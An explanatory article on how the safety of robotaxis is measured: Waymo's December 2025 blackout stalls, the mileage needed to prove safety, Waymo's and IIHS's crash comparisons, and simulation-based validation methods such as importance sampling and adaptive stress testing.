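On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. Three days later, Waymo (2025) reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes first send a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice. With so many lights out, these requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited in the road with their hazard lights on.

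An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 assistants each need a minute per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, 1,000 cars that each ask once every two hours send 500 requests an hour, and the assistants are idle more than half the time. If a power cut makes 300 cars ask at almost the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes. With twice the staff it would still wait seven and a half minutes, which is a long time for a car to be stopped in a junction.

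Some waiting robotaxis have also blocked others, according to a post on the site of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Someone may then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

During the power outages, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that public hearings later established that Waymo's cars had stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. It also reports that one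 robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Koopman, who had studied the limits of RSS, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the evidence about the delays, since the cars could evidently cross dark junctions. But the cars were designed to ask for confirmation, a practice Waymo traced to the early days of its service. A check that makes sense for a small fleet can produce more requests than a large fleet's assistants can handle.

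Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo then announced a software update that would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". With fewer requests to human assistants, queues would be shorter, but people would have fewer chances to correct the cars. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants' answers prevented mistakes. Assistants also make mistakes, as when a car passed a school bus in Austin on an assistant's advice.

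The power cut also exposed a weakness in the idea of a minimal risk condition, which is defined for a single car. One car that stops with its hazard lights on usually poses little danger, but dozens stopped across a city whose traffic lights are out can delay the fire brigade, even though each car has done what its designers intended.

Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that include backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's new rules, announced in April 2026, partly meet these demands. Emergency officials can send a company an electronic boundary, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra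 Daily News reports that the rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised cars, and let the DMV restrict a company's locations, speeds, weather and fleet size.

Fleet size is the unusual item on that list because it largely determines how many cars may need help at once but has no effect on whether a single car can cross a dark junction. The two-minute rule should help with fires and floods, where the roads around the danger are still open. In an earthquake, the network might be down and the roads blocked, so the cars could not receive the order or follow it.

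## How many miles are needed, and what the miles driven show

The most direct evidence of a driverless car's safety is how often it crashes. Counting crashes doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels or modeling the environment, because the cars drive in real traffic. But serious crashes are rare even with human drivers, so measuring their rate takes an enormous number of miles.

### The distance without a death

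Suppose a car has the same small probability R of a fatal failure in every mile. It completes one mile without a death with probability 1 − R, and n miles with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no worse than R, a tester needs a run so long that a car with exactly that rate would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − R)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

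n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − R)

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this method to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. With 95 per cent confidence, ln(1 − C) is −2.996. The death rate per mile, R, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, which is so small that ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ therefore gives an n of about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

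A car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test, since it would have 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles and only a 22 per cent chance of having none. A death lengthens the test but doesn't show that the car is worse than people. To support the same claim, the car needs about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

### Showing an improvement

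The 275 million miles would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is somewhat better takes far more miles, because two similar rates produce similar numbers of deaths. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and a car that is 20 per cent safer would have about 43. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car is safer. An 80 per cent chance would require more than 11 billion miles.

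Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for injuries and for crashes of all kinds. The table gives their results in millions of miles, all at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8,800 | 125 | 51 |
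| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11,000 | 161 | 65 |

The distance also depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Showing a 5 per cent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, but if a car cut injuries by 80 per cent, fewer than 10 million miles would probably be enough to show it. A company with a much safer car can therefore demonstrate fewer injuries long before it can demonstrate fewer deaths.

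Developers have also tried counting disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over to prevent a crash, because they happen more often than crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car can go a long way on quiet roads without a disengagement, and that near-misses may not predict the rare, difficult crashes. The first objection also applies to counting miles, since a million miles on empty streets is weak evidence of safety in city traffic.

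### When the software changes

The Mobileye team also set a much stricter target. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, partly by analogy with airbags and aircraft. That means one fatal accident per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. This distance is only a minimum for testing, because a car that exactly met the target would have a 37 per cent chance of covering it without a fatal accident. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 90 billion miles without one.

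They then argued that if a developer changes a single line of the planning software, the count has to start again, because the change might have introduced a fault that was absent during the first 30 billion miles. Taken strictly, this makes the test impossible for any company that updates its software. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, even if it changed its software only once a year, no version would reach 275 million.

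The strict version is too pessimistic. An update usually leaves most of a car's behaviour unchanged, so the miles driven before it are still relevant. But nobody knows exactly how relevant, and an update can cause new faults, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses.

### Waymo's record

Waymo regularly updates its mileage and crash figures on its website. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. These figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

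The table gives the rates of injury crashes per million miles in each city.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

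Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between cities, while the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. The size of the reduction therefore depends a great deal on the benchmark, but Waymo would still have about two-thirds fewer injury crashes even if the Phoenix benchmark applied everywhere.

The 95 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 58. Because chance can strongly affect so small a count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

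### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

People don't report every crash, and most drive on different roads from a robotaxi, so a fair comparison takes several steps.

1. Waymo takes police records of crashes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and the types of road its taxis mainly use, which excludes freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in those crashes and divides by the miles that such vehicles drove on the same types of road.
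3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Dense districts generally have more crashes per mile, so a plain average for the county would be misleading.
4. For injury crashes, it corrects for those that nobody reported to the police. The regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32 per cent go unreported. The police then know of only 68 in every 100, so the reported rate has to be divided by 0.68.

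The last step, which corrects for unreported crashes, raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82, so the correction doesn't produce the result, although critics could reasonably suspect that it does. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and for airbag deployments it has no estimate of how many crashes go unreported. The national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported may be wrong for particular cities.

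Counting vehicles instead of crashes in the second step also matters, because a robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars has. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. The fair comparison for the company is one per 100 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a company's count with the number of crashes per mile makes its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

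Excluding freeways keeps the comparison fair, but it means the 82 per cent figure is no evidence about the roads where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Crash rates also leave out some dangerous mistakes. The car that a flood swept away in San Antonio was empty, and Waymo knew of no collisions when it recalled its software over school buses.

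The figures also combine every software version since the service began. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature. The overall reduction was 82 per cent at the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure after 220 million. If the latest 100 million miles had brought a reduction of only 60 per cent, the overall figure would have fallen to about 74 per cent. Updates therefore don't seem to have made the cars much worse on average, though a steady average could easily hide a new fault that rarely causes injuries.

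### Why 271 million miles do not settle the question of deaths

Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports two fatal crashes involving a Waymo by early 2026. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him.

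It is not clear that the Waymo contributed to the death in either crash, and the result depends on how these crashes are counted. The table compares three methods at 127 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had driven by September 2025.

| Method of counting | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every fatal crash a vehicle is part of | 2 | about 2.3 |
| Each death divided among the vehicles in the crash | 0.47 | about 1.6 |
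| Only crashes the vehicle clearly caused | 0 | no comparable figure |

Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who studied the limits of RSS, prefers the second method, which divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. He prefers it because the shares add up to the true total for all vehicles. The motorcyclist's death, in a three-vehicle crash, adds a third of a death to Waymo's count, and the passenger's, in a seven-vehicle crash, adds a seventh. Waymo does better than human drivers by this method and about the same by the first, but there have been so few deaths that one more crash could change either comparison.

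Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, holds that nobody yet knows the answer. In reply, The Argument accuses him of mixing two of these methods by counting every fatal crash that involved a Waymo but comparing the result with deaths per mile for human drivers. This is the same error as comparing vehicles with crashes, and it makes Waymo look worse. The Argument agrees that there are too few deaths to draw a conclusion and relies on injuries and airbag deployments instead.

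The human rate also changes over time. Americans had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, which requires 173 million miles by the same formula, and 1.09 in 2013, which requires 275 million. The Argument cites a more recent figure of 1.26, which requires 238 million. These national rates include rural roads and motorways, unlike the city streets in Waymo's comparison. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate rate for them.

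### An independent check

Waymo's researchers produced most of the analysis described so far. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that NHTSA has required from companies since 2021. These reports included many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

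IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on passed the test. Those that passed included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years.

| | Waymo compared with human drivers |
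|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% fewer |
| All crashes, Phoenix | 76% fewer |
| All crashes, Los Angeles | 71% fewer |
| All crashes, San Francisco | 35% fewer |
| All crashes, Austin | 4% more |

The result for injuries almost matches Waymo's own, although the IIHS team used a different method and far fewer miles. The Austin result means little by itself, because Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024 and the sample was small. In San Francisco, the 35 per cent reduction in all crashes is far smaller than the 90 per cent reduction that Waymo reports for injuries. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but the gap is a good reason to specify the type of crash when describing Waymo as ten times safer.

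Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report involves judgement, so the 68 per cent reduction could be too high or too low. A moderate error would not reverse the result, because Waymo would have matched the human rate only with about 200 reportable crashes instead of 64.

The study's analysis is independent, but it relies on crash descriptions written by the companies and on Waymo's own mileage figures. The researchers say their results apply only to the driverless cars they studied, and the driving covered ended in 2024, before Waymo's largest expansion. They also think that reading every description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

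### Who hits whom

The reductions vary sharply by type of crash. On Waymo's figures to June 2026, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo's cars had 15. For injury crashes with pedestrians, the numbers are 93 and 7. For rear-end crashes they are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48 per cent.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. A robotaxi can keep a safe distance from the car in front, but it has little control over the driver behind. RSS makes a similar assumption.

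Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, other road users hit it in some other way. The reviewer thought Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78. The review relies on Waymo's own reports, which give its side of each crash.

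Most of the mistakes the review attributes to Waymo involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

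Nothing touched the Waymo, so a crash like this would not count in Waymo's comparison even on a city street. The company includes only crashes in which its own car hit something or was hit, because police records for human drivers usually leave out vehicles that made no contact. The rule is the same for both sides, but it favours robotaxis if they cause more crashes of this kind than people do, which they might well do if they stop whenever they reach the edge of their ODD.

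In one other case a moving Waymo may have been partly responsible. In January 2026 it hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a person could have. Even if that is true, a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at that hour.

### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis are new and well maintained, while the average American car is about 12 years old and lacks recent safety features. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, counts this as an advantage for Waymo that has nothing to do with its driving. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, partly addresses this by including a comparison with newer cars. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the average human-driven car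 and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. The newer cars therefore had about a fifth fewer claims than the average, which is far too small a difference to explain Waymo's record.

Koopman also points out that the human average includes drunk drivers. Alcohol played a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. Without those crashes, and assuming the mileage barely changed, the human death rate would drop to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and a car would need to drive about 466 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. A sober driver is the fairer standard for judging whether a robotaxi drives well, but a city that wants to know whether robotaxis make its streets safer has to compare them with the people who drive there now, including the drunk ones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety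 Bar* (2026) argues that even beating that average is inadequate, since human drivers kill and injure so many people.

An empty taxi has no passengers to injure, which could lower Waymo's injury rate. However, airbags can deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in crashes in which an airbag deployed is also 82 per cent.

A better objection is that the cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow. This doesn't bias the figures, because the human benchmark comes from the same cities, but it does mean they can't be assumed to hold for a winter in Denver. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison understates Waymo's advantage if its cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than people do, and overstates it if they drive a smaller share.

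Some critics think robotaxis should be compared with professional drivers. The group Impact NYC claims that Waymo has a much higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the claim. The claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figures, which imply about one such crash per 90 million miles. Ordinary drivers in Phoenix, the safest city in the comparison, have about nine times as many per mile. Unless the group defined serious injuries differently, New York's for-hire drivers would have to be extraordinarily good to do better than Waymo. Waymo says there are no public data for a proper comparison with taxis.

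Koopman's most fundamental objection is to judging robotaxis by averages. He thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will take years to learn the net effect on safety. In the meantime, he expects people to judge robotaxis incident by incident, since society will not accept a car that endangers schoolchildren just because it has fewer crashes overall. The Argument replies that such mistakes matter only in proportion to how often they happen, and that people make dangerous mistakes much more often.

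The reply is convincing on whether to allow the cars at all, because banning them would put more people in taxis with a higher rate of injury. It is less convincing on what the company owes the public once the cars are allowed. A low overall crash rate does not excuse a repeated fault that the company could repair, and NHTSA investigates such faults and oversees recalls for them regardless of that rate.

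### What other companies publish

Waymo's results are not evidence about other robotaxis, which use different software and sensors. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company in its data shared its driverless mileage.

| Company | Driverless mileage | Crash information |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | published, by city | reports to NHTSA with descriptions, and files to download |
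| Zoox | not shared | reports to NHTSA with descriptions |
| Tesla | not shared | reports to NHTSA with the descriptions blacked out |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | 118 million miles by February 2026 | the Chinese government releases no crash data |

Understanding AI found five injury crashes in Zoox's reports for August 2025 to mid-March 2026, some with a safety driver in the car. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether that is good or bad. Five crashes in one million miles would be worse than Waymo's human benchmark, and five in ten million would be much better. Tesla reported no injury crashes in the same period, after reporting two in July 2025, but outsiders can't calculate a rate for Tesla or check what happened.

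Baidu, the Chinese internet company that runs Apollo Go, is the only company whose mileage is near Waymo's, but there is no crash count from which to calculate a crash rate. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that Chinese censors take down posts about robotaxis that crash or break down. In April 2026, however, a failure too big to hide stopped Apollo Go's cars all over the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

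IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage, and to record airbag deployments and injuries the same way other federal crash databases do. Waymo supports stronger reporting rules, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), and would have little to lose from them, since it already publishes most of the information. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled in Congress.

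### How the sceptics' forecasts have held up

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They were right about deaths, since Waymo still can't show a lower death rate ten years later. Waymo gathered most of its evidence on injuries while already carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had suggested pilot studies as a step before widespread use, and Waymo's expansion from one city to the next has served much the same purpose.

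Forecasts of how long the driving would take have proved less accurate. Koopman calculated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the average driver. He assumed 300 million miles and 50,000 rides a week of five to seven miles each, which was the size of the service when he wrote. Waymo has since grown enough that, at its early 2026 pace, it would reach 300 million miles by about September of that year. His arithmetic was correct for a fleet of constant size, and driving that far without a death was a harder condition to meet than the mileage itself.

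Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye called the statistical approach "naive at best" and considered a guarantee of safety essential for public acceptance. Waymo has no proof that its cars avoid collisions, yet they injure people far less often than human drivers in the same cities, and passengers there pay to ride in them. Good average performance evidently did not require a proof. However, the miles driven are too few to test the Mobileye team's target of one fatal accident per billion hours. At 30 mph, 271 million miles is about nine million hours of driving, less than a hundredth of what is needed to begin testing that target.

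## Evidence before release: simulation, scenario tests and the safety case

A company can't test new driving software over hundreds of millions of miles before it lets the public ride. It has to find the rare failures beforehand, mostly in simulation, and then convince itself and usually a regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, but in a realistic simulator they are as rare as crashes on the road.

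### What plain simulation costs

Suppose a car fails on one trip in a million, so that p = 10^−6. The simplest way to measure p is to simulate N trips in realistic traffic and divide the number of failures by N. The relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of the true value, is about

1/√(pN)

An error of 10 per cent requires pN = 100, so the developer needs about 100 failures and has to simulate 10^8 trips to get them. If a trip lasts ten minutes and the simulator runs in real time, this takes a thousand processors almost two years. A million trips would be too few, since there is a 37 per cent chance that they contain no failures.

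### Importance sampling

Importance sampling alters the simulator so that dangerous situations come up often, and then corrects for the alteration. Let x be everything that happens in a run, f(x) its probability in realistic traffic and g(x) its probability in the altered simulator. The estimate from N runs is

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all runs that end in failure

The ratio f(x)/g(x) is the run's weight. A failure counts less the more the altered simulator raises the probability of the events that led to it.

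For example, suppose the car fails only when another driver cuts in closely and then brakes hard, and even then only 40 per cent of the time. In real traffic a close cut-in happens on one trip in 1,000, and one in 400 of these drivers then brakes hard. Multiplying the three figures gives p = 10^−6. The altered simulator makes each of the two events happen half the time, so both occur in a quarter of the runs and the car fails in 10 per cent. Each failure has the weight

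(1/1,000 × 1/400) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 10^−5

and 10 per cent of 10^−5 is 10^−6, the right answer. The relative standard error is now √(0.9/(0.1 N)), or 3/√N, which reaches 10 per cent after 900 runs. Those 900 runs replace 100 million.

The example is easy because it assumes that the engineer already knows how the car fails, which is what the tests are meant to find out. Suppose the car also fails on one trip in a million when a cyclist rides out from behind a van, and nobody thought to make such cyclists more frequent in the tests. This failure has less than a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in 900 runs. If it does appear, it has a weight of about 1 and the estimate jumps to roughly one in 900. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a developer who uses it once will almost certainly report a failure rate of about 10^−6, give or take 10 per cent, when the true rate is twice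 that.

Researchers therefore let the computer search for a good alteration. One way is to start with realistic traffic, keep the runs that came closest to a crash, adjust the simulator to make similar runs more likely, and repeat. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used such an adaptive search on a complete driving system, including its learned perception, and needed 2 to 20 times fewer runs than plain simulation in a motorway scenario. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) used a neural network to guide the alteration and reported a 43-fold saving. Both savings are useful but far smaller than the factor of 100,000 in the example.

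### Dense reinforcement learning and the curse of rarity

The difficulty comes partly from the number of decisions other road users make during a run. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute run contains 600, and its weight is the product of 600 ratios. Even if the altered simulator makes each decision only about 10 per cent more or less likely, the weights typically vary by a factor of ten in either direction, so a few heavily weighted runs dominate the estimate.

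Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced this problem by altering traffic only at the few moments that matter. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. Almost every moment in ordinary driving data is uneventful, so the program can learn nothing about crashes from it. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, the team removed the long stretches where everyone behaves as expected and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. The program learned from these when a simulated vehicle should do something dangerous. The rest of the time, the vehicles drove as people normally do, so those decisions had a ratio of 1 and left the weight unchanged.

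The team tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a motorway track and an urban track while feeding it simulated traffic. The method reached its estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain testing, but both methods rely on the same model of traffic, and the extra speed does not correct errors in that model. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the simulated ones, both estimates will be too low.

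Liu and Feng (2024), two members of the team, generalised the problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They define the curse as the rarity of safety-critical events in a space with very many variables. The combination makes failures hard to find. With only two variables, engineers could look for rare failures by testing a fine grid of values, and if failures were common, random tests would find plenty even with thousands of variables. The combination also hampers training, because a network trained on one dangerous moment among a million ordinary ones gets almost no signal about what to do in it.

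Liu and Feng see three ways forward: training on more rare events, building systems that generalise and reason better, and making the events themselves rarer, for instance with roadside sensors. They present the curse of rarity as a main reason why automated cars had fallen short of earlier promises. Waymo's injury record since then suggests that developers can get good average results despite it. The argument is stronger for the remaining failures, such as those around school buses, which came to light on public roads.

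### Adaptive stress testing

A developer trying to fix a car may find one example of a plausible failure more useful than the failure rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and researchers later applied it to cars.

The search treats the test as a game against the car. At each step a learning program chooses a disturbance a, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. It tries to cause a crash while making the sum

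log f(a₁) + log f(a₂) + … + log f(aₙ)

as large as possible, where f is the probability of each disturbance in reality. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the largest sum belongs to the most probable sequence. Suppose one crash needs a sprinting pedestrian and three large sensor errors, with a joint probability of 10^−12, and another needs a short hesitation and one missed detection, at 10^−7. The search prefers the second, which is the one worth fixing first.

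Early versions often found crashes that no car could avoid, because a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car is a fairly probable failure. In 2019, Corso and colleagues changed the reward to favour crashes in which the car breaks the RSS rules. They also added a reward for finding failures unlike those already found.

Another weakness is that a program rewarded only for crashes gets no feedback until it causes one. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a risk field, a measure of danger available throughout a run, so that near-misses also guide the learning. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses similar learning methods both to find failures and to estimate their probability. Stress testing alone doesn't yield a failure rate, and it may find no failures only because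 the search was poor.

### Scenario coverage and four open autopilots

Developers who can't test everything need to measure coverage, which is the share of a chosen list that their tests have reached. For ordinary software, the list might be the lines of code. For a car, it might be pairs of weather and road conditions within its ODD, but many different traffic situations fit each pair.

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues choose tests by working out where a driving decision changes. Sifakis helped invent model checking, yet the team considers model-based verification of these systems "virtually impossible" and relies on testing. They require that two sets of tests with the same coverage give about the same score, because otherwise the coverage figure means little.

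They divide every route into three kinds of view: an open road, a merge and a crossing. In each, they place the car under test, a second vehicle whose path may cross that car's, and a third just beyond the conflict point. They then compute the positions and speeds at which it is only just safe to go. They argue that a car that passes these tests will also pass easier ones, so a few tests can replace many. Every test has at least one safe solution, so a crash is the autopilot's fault.

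An example with invented numbers shows why random tests miss such cases. A car at rest needs to move 16 metres to clear a junction. At 2 metres per second squared this takes 4 seconds, in which an approaching vehicle at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres. If the software wrongly uses an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it calculates a time of 3.3 seconds and accepts any gap above 49 metres. Its decision is dangerous only for gaps between 49 and 60 metres. A gap chosen at random between 0 and 500 metres falls in that range about 2 per cent of the time. If two other quantities must also fall in equally narrow ranges, only about one random test in 94,000 exposes the fault.

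The four autopilots were Apollo, Autoware and the ones that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. All had major defects, including crashes, software failures and traffic violations. The crashes happened mainly because the autopilots overestimated what the car could do as it switched from approaching a junction carefully to crossing it. Some autopilots also assumed unrealistic acceleration or braking, and some waited so long that they would hold up traffic.

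These are free research systems, so commercial robotaxis may not share their defects. The tests also leave out perception, because they give the autopilot a correct description of its surroundings. Inferring that an autopilot will pass easy cases because it passed hard ones assumes that it is sensibly designed, and a neural network could pass at 60 metres and fail at 70. Still, mature open-source software failed tests that had a safe solution, which is reason enough to distrust a long run of successes in random tests.

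### Generative world models

An end-to-end network, like Tesla's, needs images rather than a list of objects, and the images have to change when the car steers. Playing back a recording doesn't work, because the scene continues as if the car had repeated its original actions. A generative world model is a neural network that produces the next sensor data from the previous data and the car's actions, so it can supply views that no camera recorded.

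Several developers now use generative models to simulate driving. Wayve, a British company, published GAIA-2 in 2025, which generates video from several cameras at once and lets engineers specify the weather, the road and the other vehicles. Tesla described a similar simulator in October 2025. In February 2026 Waymo presented one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It produces matching camera and laser data, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road.

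A simulated elephant test can reveal a fault, but it can't by itself show how often the fault will matter. Importance sampling needs f(x), the probability of the scene in real traffic, and generating a scene with an elephant on request doesn't provide that probability. The model may also render the elephant wrongly, or make drivers react to it as they would to a stalled lorry. A failure in such a scene deserves investigation, but a pass is weaker evidence, because the generator may have left out whatever would have confused the car's real sensors.

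### A new driving policy can break the simulator

Developers check a simulator by comparing it with recorded trips. If the simulated car brakes, waits and nearly crashes as often as the real one did, they have some reason to trust the simulator. But those recordings show how people behaved around the old software. If the old version always waited for a large gap before merging and the new one edges into small ones, the recordings contain few examples of how drivers respond to a car edging in. The simulator's prediction of whether they give way is then a guess. A simulator that was accurate for the old version may therefore be badly wrong for the new one in the situations the update changed.

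Running more simulations doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how other drivers behave. If 3 per cent of real drivers refuse to give way to a merging car but only 1 per cent of simulated drivers do, the estimated crash rate from such merges may be a third of the true rate, however small its statistical error.

Defenders fairly reply that most of the simulator carries over to a new driving policy, because braking physics and camera optics don't depend on the policy. Updates are also usually small, and a developer can first run the new version with safety drivers, compare the simulator's predictions with what happens, and correct them before a wide release. This works well for common events such as hard braking or being refused a gap, but it can't confirm the predicted rate of deaths, because deaths are too rare to measure in test driving.

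The altered traffic in importance sampling has a related but milder problem. Engineers usually design it around a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the car, and the car being tested may fail in situations that this traffic does not target. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several surrogates and adjusts the mix as results come in. The weights still give the right answer on average, so a poor match between surrogate and car mainly increases the number of runs needed.

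### Known and unknown situations

No single method covers every failure, so developers have to keep track of what each has covered. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts situations into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | the car copes, and tests confirm it | the developer must fix the car or restrict its ODD |
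| **Unknown** | harmless surprises | the developer must search for these |

The aim is to make both unsafe areas small enough. Engineers shrink the known area through redesign, better sensors or limits on where the car drives, such as the flood restrictions Waymo introduced in April 2026. They explore the unknown area with random simulation, stress testing and road miles, and each situation they discover moves into the top row.

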